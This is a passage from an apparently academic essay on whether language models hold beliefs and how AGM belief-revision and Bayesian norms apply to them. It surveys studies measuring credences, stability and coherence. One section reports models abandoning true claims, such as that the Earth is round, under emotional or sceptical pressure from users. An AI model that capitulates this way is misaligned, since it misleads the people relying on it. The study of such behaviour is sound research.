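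Jonathan Birch argues that the apparent conversation partner is an illusion, because only the transcript and the weights connect one step of the conversation to the next, and these are too little for a continuing mind. Keeling and Street (2026) reply that a simulated character could be psychologically continuous. Beckmann and Butlin point to the cached states through which a model draws on earlier text. Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, has 64,000 separate channels from the first 100 tokens to the next one. The model can rebuild everything in those channels from the transcript and the weights, as Beckmann and Butlin accept, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds.

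They also changed the cached states while leaving the text alone. They used a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as a conscious being. When they asked it ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. After they shifted the cached states of its earlier replies by about 15% towards its usual character as an assistant, it called itself a language model all ten times. This preliminary experiment suggests that the character partly depends on the model's stored internal activity, even though the text normally determines that activity.

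The last candidate is the character. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that companies train their models to be. On one view, a mind lasts as long as one persona is active in one conversation. On another, a persona is the same mind in every conversation where the model adopts it.

| Whose beliefs | What would revise them | What would not |
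|---|---|---|
| The trained model's | Retraining or model editing | Anything a user types |
| The model's in one conversation | New text in the context | A correction in somebody else's conversation |
| The thread's | New text, even after a switch of model | A correction in another thread |
| A persona's in one conversation | New text, while the persona stays the same | A switch to another persona |
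| A persona's in all conversations | Retraining or editing, for every conversation; new text, for one | A change that affects only other personas |

If a persona is one mind everywhere, that mind may hold incompatible beliefs when users give it conflicting accounts of a recent event. Beckmann and Butlin answer that such a mind has many branches, and that branches with different experiences can differ as a person's beliefs differ from one year to the next. That may preserve the unity of the mind, but AGM theory still requires a separate belief set for each branch, because a combined set would be inconsistent. *The Artificial Self* holds that there are several coherent ways to draw the boundaries of an AI's identity. Anyone who speaks of correcting a model's beliefs therefore needs to choose one.

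### Simulators and databases

On the simulator view, a pre-trained model has no opinions of its own but can produce the speech of many characters, such as a knowledgeable doctor, a Shakespearean villain or a conspiracy theorist. Its training text comes from people who disagree, and to predict what a flat-Earther will write next, it has to predict claims that the Earth is flat. On this view, the question of what the model believes about the Earth's shape has no answer until someone specifies a character.

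This complicates revision in two ways. If a user corrects a birthday and the model changes its answer, the character may have learned something, or the model may have switched to a character who agrees with whatever people say. Also, someone who edits the weights to correct a fact should not want every character to change. After a successful correction, the assistant should give the right birthday for Schrems, but a story character who is mistaken about it should be able to stay mistaken.

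Beckmann and Butlin think recent research calls for a substantial change to this view. Further training makes the assistant a privileged character that the model adopts by default, and some changes of character go deeper than others. In work they cite by Sturgeon and colleagues, convincing impersonations of historical figures left the model's internal representations of truth largely intact, while narrow training that made a model broadly malicious changed those representations more widely. An assistant impersonating Darwin may thus keep its own beliefs, as an actor does. If so, a correction can be addressed to the assistant, but somebody has to check that the assistant is answering.

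On the database view, a model is a store of information that people can consult. Shanahan accepts that a model "stores" or "contains" knowledge in the sense in which an encyclopedia does. Revision is then a task for whoever maintains the store. Belief revision theory still applies, since it grew partly out of the problem of updating databases, but its rules become specifications that the maintainers choose. If they change the year of Schrems's birth, they also decide whether to change his age when he began his campaigns. The maintainers set the entrenchment ranking, and the model is not rational for following it or irrational for violating it.

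The false story about Holmen does not fit this view well. An encyclopedia contains its errors before anyone reads it, so an editor can search for the wrong entry. ChatGPT may have had no story about Holmen's children until Holmen asked it who he was. The simulator view could more easily explain the answer as a continuation of text that reads like a news report about a Norwegian. In that case, ChatGPT had no belief about the murders to give up, and OpenAI would have to change the model's tendency to produce biographies for names it has little information about.

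## How stable are the beliefs that can be measured in a model?

ChatGPT falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered two of his children. That one answer was not enough to establish whether ChatGPT believed anything about him or had made up a story on the spot. Somebody would have had to check whether ChatGPT gave the same answer when the question was reworded or repeated, kept to it under argument, and relied on it in other tasks. A model can be stable in some of these ways but not others, so the claim that language models have no stable beliefs could be true for some kinds of stability and false for others.

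### Three ways to measure a belief

The simplest way to measure a model's belief is to ask it, for example, whether the report comes from Oslo, or how probable that is on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model generates its reply like any other text, and the probabilities it states may be inconsistent with each other. Zhu and Griffiths found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that models' probability judgments often broke the rules of probability theory, in much the same way as people's do. Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 14 out of 20 answers name Oslo, they take the model's confidence in Oslo to be 0.7.

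Researchers can instead read the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. In one common method, they show the model a question and its own answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and offer the choices "(a) Yes" and "(b) No". The model's confidence in its answer is the probability of "(a)" divided by the combined probability of "(a)" and "(b)". A single run is enough, because the model computes the probabilities before the software picks a token.

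The remaining method is to train a probe on the model's internal activity as it reads statements known to be true or false, and then apply the probe to new statements. A probe can detect things that other measures miss. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), for example, concerns errors that show up in probes but not in the model's confidence. Most of the evidence on stability so far comes from asking models questions and from token probabilities, so it is little help in determining whether a model's internal activity changes when its answers do.

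### A credence from token probabilities

Hofweber and colleagues get a credence out of next-token probabilities by turning a claim into a yes-or-no question. For a claim p, they put "Is it the case that p?" to the model and add up the probabilities of all the replies that agree, which gives the assent probability as(p). The replies that disagree give the dissent probability ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

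cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose the question is whether the report comes from Oslo. The model gives a total probability of 0.54 to replies that assent and 0.18 to replies that dissent. The remaining 0.28 goes to replies that do neither, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot comment on this". The credence is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.18) = 0.75.

The probability of "yes" alone would be too low, because the model might also agree by saying "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". If "yes" has a probability of 0.45, the other ways of agreeing add 0.09, for a total of 0.54. That is still too low, because a model that avoids the question hasn't expressed any doubt about Oslo. Dividing by assent plus dissent removes the evasions. Nobody can list every way of agreeing, so Hofweber and colleagues also offer an approximation that uses only "yes" and "no". If "no" accounts for all the dissent, "yes"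 and "no" sum to 0.63, and the approximation gives 0.45 / 0.63, or about 0.71.

Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that it does", which combine agreement with a comment on the model's own confidence. Counting such replies would make it harder to ask separately whether that comment matches the credence. The formula also allows incoherent credences, such as 0.75 that the report comes from Oslo and 0.40 that it does not. They regard such incoherence as a fault in the model's rationality, which a definition of credence should be able to reveal.

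The formula measures only "revealed belief", so it gives the wrong credence for a model that lies. It also leaves out evasions, so a model that evades the question with a probability of 0.97, assents with 0.02 and dissents with 0.01 gets a credence of 0.67, even though it rarely answers. Finally, the formula uses one wording of the question with no conversation before it. An earlier message can change every probability in the formula, so a credence of 0.75 describes the model in one context, and only further measurements can show whether it is stable.

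### Across wordings

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a model's belief as a hidden number that each of the model's answers reflects imperfectly. They infer this number from some of the answers and test whether it predicts the others.

Researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, each case was a patient from an American health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second domain used transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to identify hidden werewolves, and the unknown was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, the model read a description of a social science experiment and had to judge which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

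For every case, the model answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the unknown was, as a number, on a verbal scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One left the standard to the model, and the other 12 set four standards, each framed in three equivalent ways. For one standard, the first prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. The second said that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. The third offered a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. A model that puts the probability at 0.15 should decline to screen in the first two and decline the bet in the third. It should accept a bet that wins nine points and loses one, because the expected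 gain of 9 × 0.15 is more than the expected loss of 0.85.

The hidden number z lies between 0 and 1. For a decision prompt j, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit P(yes to j | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z / (1 − z). The numbers α_j and β_j describe how a model responds to prompt j and are the same for every case, so z is all that distinguishes one patient from another. Since β_j is positive, a higher z can only make "yes" more likely. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, explains why some such restriction is necessary: any behaviour at all fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences.

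Smolin and Wilder estimated α_j and β_j from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions correctly ordered 80% to 95% of the pairs of cases with different answers (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, where guessing would score 0.5). They also accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models did much worse, and scores generally rose with capability across the nine models, which included Gemma 3 4B at the weak end and GPT-5.6 Terra at the strong end. Neither adding a second hidden number nor allowing more complicated curves improved the predictions.

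In a harder test, the parameters were fitted on two framings and used to predict decisions in the third, or fitted on two domains and used to predict the third, or both at once. Predictions stayed accurate for the strongest models but became considerably less accurate for weaker ones. For the best models, the probability they stated when asked was enough to recover over 90% of the predictive performance of all the answers together. Asking strong models for a probability therefore measures their beliefs better than the method's reputation suggests.

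The weaker models also showed framing effects, often needing a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing, as a cautious person might. GPT-5.6 Terra stayed close to the instructed thresholds in all three framings.

This is good evidence that strong models' judgments are stable across wordings, at least in problems of this kind. But every prompt contained the full case, so a model could have worked out its judgment afresh each time and reached a similar result, as a calculator does when someone re-enters a sum. A fact such as Max Schrems's birthday, by contrast, has to come from the model's weights when the prompt doesn't supply it. A model may therefore judge the patient's case consistently but give inconsistent answers about the birthday.

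### Across repeated samples

Smolin and Wilder also tested how much a model's judgment depends on the reasoning it happens to write first. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five times about each of 30 cases per domain, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. Typically, about half of the variation among answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, so answers that followed the same reasoning tended to agree more than answers that followed separate reasoning.

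In a second experiment, the models reasoned about each case 20 times and answered all 16 prompts each time. An answer generally predicted other answers given after the same reasoning better than it predicted answers given after different reasoning, sometimes by a wide margin. Answers given after different reasoning still predicted each other to some extent. The weights and the case therefore fix part of the judgment, and the rest depends on what the model writes as it reasons. The figure of one half is a share of the variation, not its size, so the answers may all still lie close together.

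Another test is whether a model's probabilities drift when it learns nothing new. If a forecaster expects to think rain less likely by this evening, and can already see why, she should think it less likely now. Her current credence should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how probable each is. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. Falck and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models violate the martingale property on artificial tasks such as generating random numbers.

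Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested whether a model's probabilities drift when it answers the same ordinary multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers still in the context. Those answers contain no new evidence about the question, so the probabilities shouldn't change on average. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6, which rises to 0.7 if it picks A and falls to 0.45 if it picks something else. The average is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60, so there is no drift. If the probability stayed at 0.6 after a different pick, the average would be 0.66, and the model would be drifting towards A.

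Llama 3.1 8B drifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then settled, and OLMo 3 7B showed a similar early drift. The drift shrank when Kim and colleagues put a few of the model's ordinary answers at the start of the sequence, and also when they trained the model to make its early predictions match its later ones. They conclude that the model has a coherent belief but doesn't reach it immediately.

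The accuracy figures don't fit this conclusion well. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama got 78% right when asked directly but only 50% when Kim and colleagues judged it by its long sequences of answers. If the settled state were the model's real belief, it would be odd for it to be so much less accurate than the first reply. The prompt may have changed the task by asking for a list of 100 letters that looked like random draws. With five ordinary answers at the start, accuracy returned to 78%. Kim and colleagues point out that a steady average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it, and they warn that their method also steadies false beliefs. The experiment is better evidence that repetition can change a model's answers than that the model has a stable belief.

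Some states may not last even from one turn to the next. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a guessing game in which a model secretly chooses a target and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The models' targets shifted as the game went on. A person would remember their choice, but the model's target appears nowhere in the transcript, and several targets may fit the answers given so far, so nothing in the text prevents the model from switching.

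### Under argument

A believer should give way to good evidence, so a test of whether its beliefs are stable under argument needs arguments that contain no evidence. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) ran such a test in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* on five claims: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4. Most of these would be among the last beliefs that a believer with a sensible entrenchment ranking would give up.

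The researchers asserted the opposite of each true claim and, once the model had rejected the false version, pressured it to accept it. In some messages they asked the model to trust the user as a friend or partner. In others they argued that it only repeats patterns from its training data and so cannot know anything, used its earlier concessions against it, or criticised its style of arguing. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgment about the true one, but not if it only admitted some uncertainty.

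All eight models available in October 2025, among them GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, eventually gave up the belief being challenged, typically within three to eight turns. DeepSeek Reasoner agreed that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and take a risk. Eight successors from February 2026, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, held out longer. Some resisted the appeals to friendship that had worked on the earlier models, and gave up the belief only after sceptical arguments about their knowledge or attacks on how they argued. According to Sokol and colleagues, no model took the obvious alternative of admitting that it couldn't answer the argument and keeping the belief anyway.

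The study shows that these failures happen but not how often. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure if the model failed in any run. They don't report in how many runs the model endorsed the false claim and in how many it only suspended judgment, although declining to say what shape the Earth is after a long argument about scepticism is much less serious than declaring it flat. It is also unclear how often models went back to the right answer, because one passage in the paper describes the conversation as stopping as soon as the model gives way, and another describes it as continuing for 20 turns regardless.

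Sokol and colleagues conclude only that these claims were not protected in every conversation. They did not test trivial facts for comparison, so the models may still protect arithmetic better than, say, the date of a minor battle. The study also did not test people. A model that writes "Just you and me. The Earth is flat" may have started playing a character who agrees with the user, while the assistant's own belief stayed the same. The researchers told the models not to pretend and excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that a model could play along without saying so.

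In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) told models that their answers were incorrect and recorded whether they changed them. A consistent model should change its answer more readily when it was less confident in it. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small on questions about facts, graduate-level science, arithmetic and computer code. On a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means that a model's tendency to keep its answer rises steadily with its confidence, the models generally had moderately positive scores. The two GPT models scored clearly higher than the rest, and the Gemini models scored no higher than the small open ones.

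The same small change to a model's instructions can appear to improve consistency considerably or hardly at all, depending on how researchers measure the belief. When Pal and colleagues told the three open models to state a confidence at the end of their first answer, consistency rose by 0.19 if they measured confidence by repeated sampling, but by only 0.01 if they used token probabilities.

### Between word and action

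Pal and colleagues also tested whether models act on their confidence. They first offered each model a bet on a fair coin in a market that put the probability of heads at 0.25 or 0.75. At 0.25, heads is underpriced, so the right bet is on heads. Every model except Gemma chose the right side every time. The models then gave probabilities for real forecasting questions, such as whether a leading AI company would reach a certain revenue, and bet on them against the odds from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The questions had opened after the models' training data ended, and the researchers stressed in the prompt that the models should bet in line with their beliefs.

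Each model bet at most 79% of the time on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side in most cases. When the models were supposed to maximise logarithmic utility, which rewards cautious bets, most placed bets that were further from their ideal bets than not betting would have been.

This is partly excusable, because the models saw the market's odds only when they came to bet, and other people's forecasts are evidence. A model that puts an event at 0.8 and sees a market price of 0.5 might reasonably move to 0.6 and bet less. But moving part of the way towards the market doesn't normally take a forecaster past it, so this can explain small bets much better than bets on the wrong side. The direction of the models' bets also barely depended on which utility function they were supposed to maximise, with a correlation of about 90%, so something consistent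 other than the confidence Pal and colleagues had measured was guiding the bets.

In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could call a search tool guaranteed to be right. They were supposed to use it only when unsure. Most searched somewhat more when their confidence was low, but Llama's token probabilities and Mistral's stated confidence had almost no relation to whether they searched. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. The models' stated confidence helped predict whether they were right, yet they kept answering when the penalty for a mistake was high and declining would have been better.

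Pal and colleagues averaged the results for each way of measuring confidence. Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that is 80% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.2.

| Measure of confidence | Average calibration error | Average consistency with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Stated confidence | 0.13 | 0.36 |
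| Repeated samples | 0.12 | 0.61 |

Stated confidence is far better calibrated than token probabilities but predicts behaviour less well. However, the last column does not compare the measures fairly, because Pal and colleagues used repeated samples only in the experiment where users challenged the answers, and stated confidence only in the bets and the searches. They accept that the measures may miss the belief a model acts on, and think it possible that there is no fixed internal confidence to find.

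These results seem to contradict Smolin and Wilder, who found that a strong model's stated probability predicts its decisions very well. Part of the difference comes from how each study defines consistency. Suppose a model accepts a bet only when its stated probability is at least 0.6, although the bet is worth taking from 0.33. It will turn down many bets that are worth taking by its own probabilities, and Pal and colleagues would count these refusals as inconsistent. The same model could score almost perfectly in Smolin and Wilder's main analysis, which estimates a separate threshold for each prompt and then tests only whether the decisions follow z. The weaker models were reluctant to bet in this way.

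But the two studies disagree about whether better models are more consistent. Smolin and Wilder found that consistency rises with capability and that the strongest models come close to the instructed thresholds. Pal and colleagues found a moderate average correlation of 0.51 between consistency and task performance, and only 0.17 between consistency and calibration. Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much weaker models. Pal and colleagues tested models considerably older than GPT-5.6 Terra, which may fully explain the disagreement. The tasks also differ, since a forecasting question supplies far less information than a patient's file, and Smolin and Wilder had the models reason before every answer. Until somebody runs both tests on the same models, the safest reading is that the gap between what models say and what they do was large in the models of 2024 and 2025 and is much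 smaller in recent ones, at least when the models are given the relevant facts.

The result on core beliefs doesn't conflict with Smolin and Wilder's, because Sokol and colleagues spent most of their study arguing with their models and Smolin and Wilder never did. A model could give coherent answers about a patient under all 16 prompts and still abandon its judgment after ten minutes of pressure from a user who insists on something plainly false.

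### Stable answers and correct updating

A belief could be stable in all these respects and still change by the wrong amount when the model sees new evidence. An earlier version of *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal and colleagues) compares the credence a model reports after seeing evidence with the one it should have reached by updating its earlier credence. The average difference was as high as 30%.

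In the report example, learning that the report does not come from Oslo should lower the credence that Smith wrote it from 0.6 to 0.25. Suppose a model gave the same prior credence and the same two likelihoods, but then put the credence in Smith's authorship at 0.55. That is 30 percentage points higher than its other three answers imply. The model might give these four answers every time, under any wording, and so appear perfectly stable. Someone would find the error only by comparing the answers, and even then the comparison wouldn't show which of the four is wrong.

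## Which norms of rational belief apply to such a system?

If a model assigns a credence of 0.55 to Smith being the author when its earlier answers imply 0.25, it has made a mistake only if the rules of probability apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues call a system arational if norms of rationality don't apply to it, and irrational if they do apply and the system breaks them. A toaster is arational, whereas someone is irrational if they believe both that Paris is in France and that it isn't.

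Hofweber and colleagues hold that synchronic norms, which govern how beliefs should fit together at one time, apply to language models trained for truthfulness. They argue that diachronic norms, which govern how beliefs should change and include Bayesian conditioning, do not yet apply to any language model.

The first half follows from their view that such training can make truth the standard for a model's internal states. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, so a model that holds both fails that standard. A model that has only been pre-trained has a different task. In its training text, for example, people who ask whether Napoleon was short might get the answer "yes" 70% of the time, and people who ask whether he was not short might get "yes" 60% of the time, because others tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. A model that reproduces both figures has learnt its text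 perfectly, even though its credences in the claim and its negation add up to 1.3.

Developers can change what a model believes by editing or retraining it. Hofweber and colleagues regard this as something that happens to the model from outside, not as the model's response to evidence, so they don't assess it as rational or irrational. Synchronic norms still apply to the resulting beliefs. If engineers correct the year of birth that a model gives for Max Schrems and the model still gives the age it gave before, it now violates a coherence norm. But coherence doesn't favour the correction, since restoring the false year would remove the contradiction just as well as changing the age.

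### The accuracy argument

It is fairly obvious why a believer who aims at truth should avoid contradictions, but less obvious why its credences in a claim and its negation should add up to exactly 1. Hofweber and colleagues rely on an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. It measures the inaccuracy of credences by their squared distance from the truth, known as the Brier score. For a claim p and its negation, the score is

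(v(p) − cr(p))² + (v(¬p) − cr(¬p))²

where v is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. Take a model with a credence of 0.8 that Smith wrote the report and 0.4 that he did not.

| Credences in p and ¬p | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

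The coherent credences are more accurate whether or not Smith wrote the report, so showing that the model would gain by switching to them requires no information about Smith. On a graph with the credence in p on one axis and the credence in ¬p on the other, the two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and all coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them. The nearest point on that line to (0.8, 0.4) is (0.7, 0.3), and the path between these two points meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance to either truth is therefore greater from (0.8, 0.4) than from (0.7, 0.3), by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whichever possibility is true.

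The argument doesn't determine what the model's credence in p should be, because any coherent pair with a credence in p between about 0.684 and 0.707 would beat 0.8 and 0.4 in both cases. Coherent credences can also be less accurate than incoherent ones. If Smith wrote the report, the coherent credences 0.1 and 0.9 score 1.62, far worse than the incoherent pair.

Incoherent credences can also cost money. Someone who pays 80 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if p is true, and 40 cents for one that returns a dollar if p is false, spends $1.20 and gets back $1 either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that models' forecasts about stock returns were incoherent enough for a bettor to exploit.

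All this assumes that the model has credences. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find this plausible but consider the current evidence inconclusive. The arithmetic in the table works for any published figures, though, so people who rely on a model's stated probabilities have a reason to want them coherent even if they don't express beliefs. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) similarly proposes norms for how AI systems express confidence and weigh evidence, whether or not they have real beliefs. But if a system has no beliefs, such norms can only be instructions to its developers, and the system is still arational.

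### Learning from inconsistent text

Even where coherence norms apply, an inconsistent answer need not show that a model is irrational. Developers pre-train a chatbot on text full of disagreements and then train it to be truthful, so a model that reproduces those disagreements succeeds at the first task but fails at the second. According to Hofweber and colleagues, people face no such conflict because they learn from the world, which contains no contradictions even when the evidence about it is mixed.

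Inconsistency in a model's beliefs could come from its training text or from a failure of rationality. To separate the two explanations, Hofweber and colleagues propose pre-training a model on text whose consistency researchers control. If the text were fully consistent, any inconsistency in the model's beliefs would be a failure of rationality. Ordinary training text is too large and varied for anyone to check. In a related experiment with partly artificial text, a model's probabilities tracked the amount of incoherence in its training text. Hofweber and colleagues think this largely supports the view that rational norms affect models. I would expect the same result from a system that had simply learnt its text and was subject to no rational norms.

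Even training on consistent texts may not give a model consistent beliefs. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small models from scratch on consistent texts in an artificial language that could express only orderings, such as that one thing comes before another. The models' beliefs were still inconsistent. An earlier study, *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, explains how this can happen. The models it examined treated each sentence separately and believed it in proportion to how many texts asserted it.

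Suppose three websites report the result of a race. One has Anna first, then Ben, then Clara. Another has Ben, Clara, Anna, and the last has Clara, Anna, Ben. Each report is consistent, but two put Anna ahead of Ben, two put Ben ahead of Clara, and two put Clara ahead of Anna. A model that believes whatever most of its texts assert will have three beliefs that can't all be true. Yet credences of 2/3 in each claim would be coherent, because anyone who thought the three reports equally likely to be right should have them. The model may therefore break a norm for all-or-nothing belief without breaking any norm for credences.

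### What could count as a model's evidence?

The argument that norms of updating don't apply to models depends on the premise that models have no evidence. Hofweber and colleagues say that people get evidence by observing the world or by communicating with others, and object that language models can't perceive anything. Training a model on pictures doesn't help if they come from comic books, which aren't connected to the world in the right way. But they never explain why communication wouldn't be enough. Nobody remembers being born, so Schrems knows his birthday only from his parents and from documents. If that testimony is evidence for him, the date he types into a chat could be evidence for ChatGPT.

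One reply is that the text in a model's context is just something to continue. If a user pastes in the opening of a novel in which the Moon is made of glass, the model will write more about a glass Moon, even though the novel isn't evidence about the Moon. So a change in a model's answers after new text doesn't by itself show that the model treats the text as evidence. Its response should also depend on how likely the text is to be true.

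*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In one test, two sources contradicted each other, and one had been right more often in the past. The researchers then swapped the sources' track records and changed nothing else. GPT-6 Sol always sided with the source that had the better record, so its choice reversed every time. When asked, Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records had no effect on its choices. Claude Opus 4.7 was in between, with a shift of 33 percentage points.

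In another test, changing the order of the reports shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by almost 44 points, although the order had no bearing on which report was true. Adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence to the prompt increased two Qwen models' sensitivity to reliability by 39 and 47 points. Whether a report in the context works as evidence therefore depends on the model and even on the prompt.

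Text can also change how a model represents something that the text doesn't describe directly. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A probe could read from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Each new move gives information about the board, and the model's internal state changes to fit it. The lists contained no false moves, however, so the result doesn't show that the model could doubt what it read.

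Betz and Richardson doubt that perception is necessary for rational belief. If it were, they argue, people could learn principles such as those of logic only from experience, which would be strange for principles that hold whatever the world is like. This suggests that a model could reason well without perception, but not that it has evidence. Someone might know Bayes's rule without any experience and still have nothing to apply it to. Their experiment is more persuasive. After training on their own text had made the models' beliefs more coherent, Betz and Richardson introduced new statements. The models' other credences shifted roughly as Bayesian conditioning requires, provided that the models continued to train on their own text. This training changed the weights, but the result looks more like a response to evidence than an engineer's edit does.

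The case is strongest for tool results. Hofweber and colleagues accept that a suitable camera could give a model something like perception, and a chatbot that fetches a live temperature reading already receives text that depends on the weather. A user's correction is weaker evidence, because the user may be mistaken or lying, but Bayesian conditioning allows for unreliable witnesses through the likelihoods. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, treat text in the prompt as evidence in this way, although the models they tested did not consistently follow Bayesian rules. Norms of updating therefore probably apply to capable models within a conversation. Hofweber and colleagues are more convincing about edits to the weights. Once a conversation has ended, the model also has no updated state for such norms to govern.

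### Beliefs as commitments

AGM theory still needs a belief set to revise. Isaac Levi interprets that set as a set of commitments, so it doesn't have to be stored anywhere. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, that whoever asserts a claim becomes answerable for what others can infer from it. A model that gives Schrems's year of birth is committed to his age and can't deny it without incoherence.

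These obligations hold only between answers that rest on the same assumptions and are meant in the same way. A model that says the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees may give a smaller sum when asked about hyperbolic geometry, and a sarcastic answer doesn't commit it to what the words literally mean.

Levi's reading preserves belief sets and the requirements of closure and consistency, but it makes AGM theory a standard for auditing a model's answers rather than a description of a process inside the model. An observer can list what the model has asserted in a conversation, treat that list as a belief base, work out what follows from it, and check later answers against the result. But the list contains no ranking, so it doesn't determine which of two conflicting assertions the model should withdraw.

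A commitment also has to belong to someone. A person who forgets a promise is still bound by it, because others can remind the person who made it. If ChatGPT asserts something to one user and denies it to another, it has broken a commitment only if the same speaker took part in both conversations. It would also be odd to hold a model to replies that a developer wrote into the transcript.

### Supposing instead of learning

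In *Supposing versus learning*, Bonanno argues that AGM theory can be read as a theory of reasoning from suppositions rather than of changing one's mind. On this reading, q belongs to K ∗ p exactly when the believer thinks that if p were the case, q would be the case. The formalism doesn't rule this out, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it has no explicit representation of time.

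Bonanno illustrates the difference between supposing something and learning it with a friend who has complained for years about a long commute and is looking at three houses. House A is the closest to work, B is the next closest, and C is larger. The friend makes an offer on one of them, and Bonanno assumes it was A because the commute seems to matter most to the friend. If asked to suppose it wasn't A, Bonanno would say B, because a supposition needs no explanation and leaves the assumption about the commute in place. A reliable report that it wasn't A does need an explanation. Perhaps size mattered more to the friend than Bonanno had thought, in which case the offer may have been for C.

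Premises in a prompt fit this reading well. A user who writes "Assume that the report does not come from Oslo. Who wrote it?" wants to know what would follow and isn't trying to change the model's beliefs. Those beliefs stay the same, so no revised state has to persist after the question is answered. As a rule for learning, the Success postulate seems to require far too much trust in new information, but here it reduces to the triviality that if p is the case, then p is the case. A model can accept a false premise, such as a wrong birthday, for the sake of argument without being misled.

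The drawback is that AGM theory no longer covers learning. Schrems wants ChatGPT to learn his date of birth, not to suppose that he was born on another day. Bonanno leaves open which axioms would suit a genuine change of belief, and whether AGM theory can be precisely shown to fit supposing better. The example of the houses shows that supposing a sentence can lead to different conclusions from learning it, so a model has to determine which of the two a message calls for. A bare statement such as "the report does not come from Oslo" often leaves that unclear.

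### Rationality at a single moment

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden denies that any basic norms of rationality relate a person's beliefs at different times. He holds that what people ought to believe depends on their present mental state, and that their past matters only through its effect on that state. Sarah Moss defends a closely related view.

The obvious difficulty is Hedden's case of Fickle Frank, a physicist who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence. Hedden agrees that Frank is irrational, but says this is because his beliefs don't match his evidence at each moment. Physicists at a conference may reasonably disagree because their evidence differs. If they all had the same evidence, they should agree too.

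Hedden supports the view with puzzles about personal identity. In one, a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. But Hedden argues that we can work out what the duplicate in Los Angeles should believe from her evidence alone. Providers of language models create a similar puzzle when they run the same weights in many conversations at once. If Hedden is right, researchers can judge the beliefs in each conversation by the evidence available there, without deciding whether one believer takes part in all of them.

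In place of ordinary conditioning, Hedden proposes what he calls Synchronic Conditionalization:

Pₜ(H) = P(H | Eₜ)

Here Eₜ is all the evidence the believer has at time t, and P is the prior it would be rational to have before any evidence. As long as the believer only gains evidence, this rule gives the same credences as conditioning on each new piece as it arrives. The two rules differ when the believer loses evidence. People who can no longer remember what they had for breakfast should become less sure of it, but under ordinary conditioning they would stay certain, since they have learnt nothing new.

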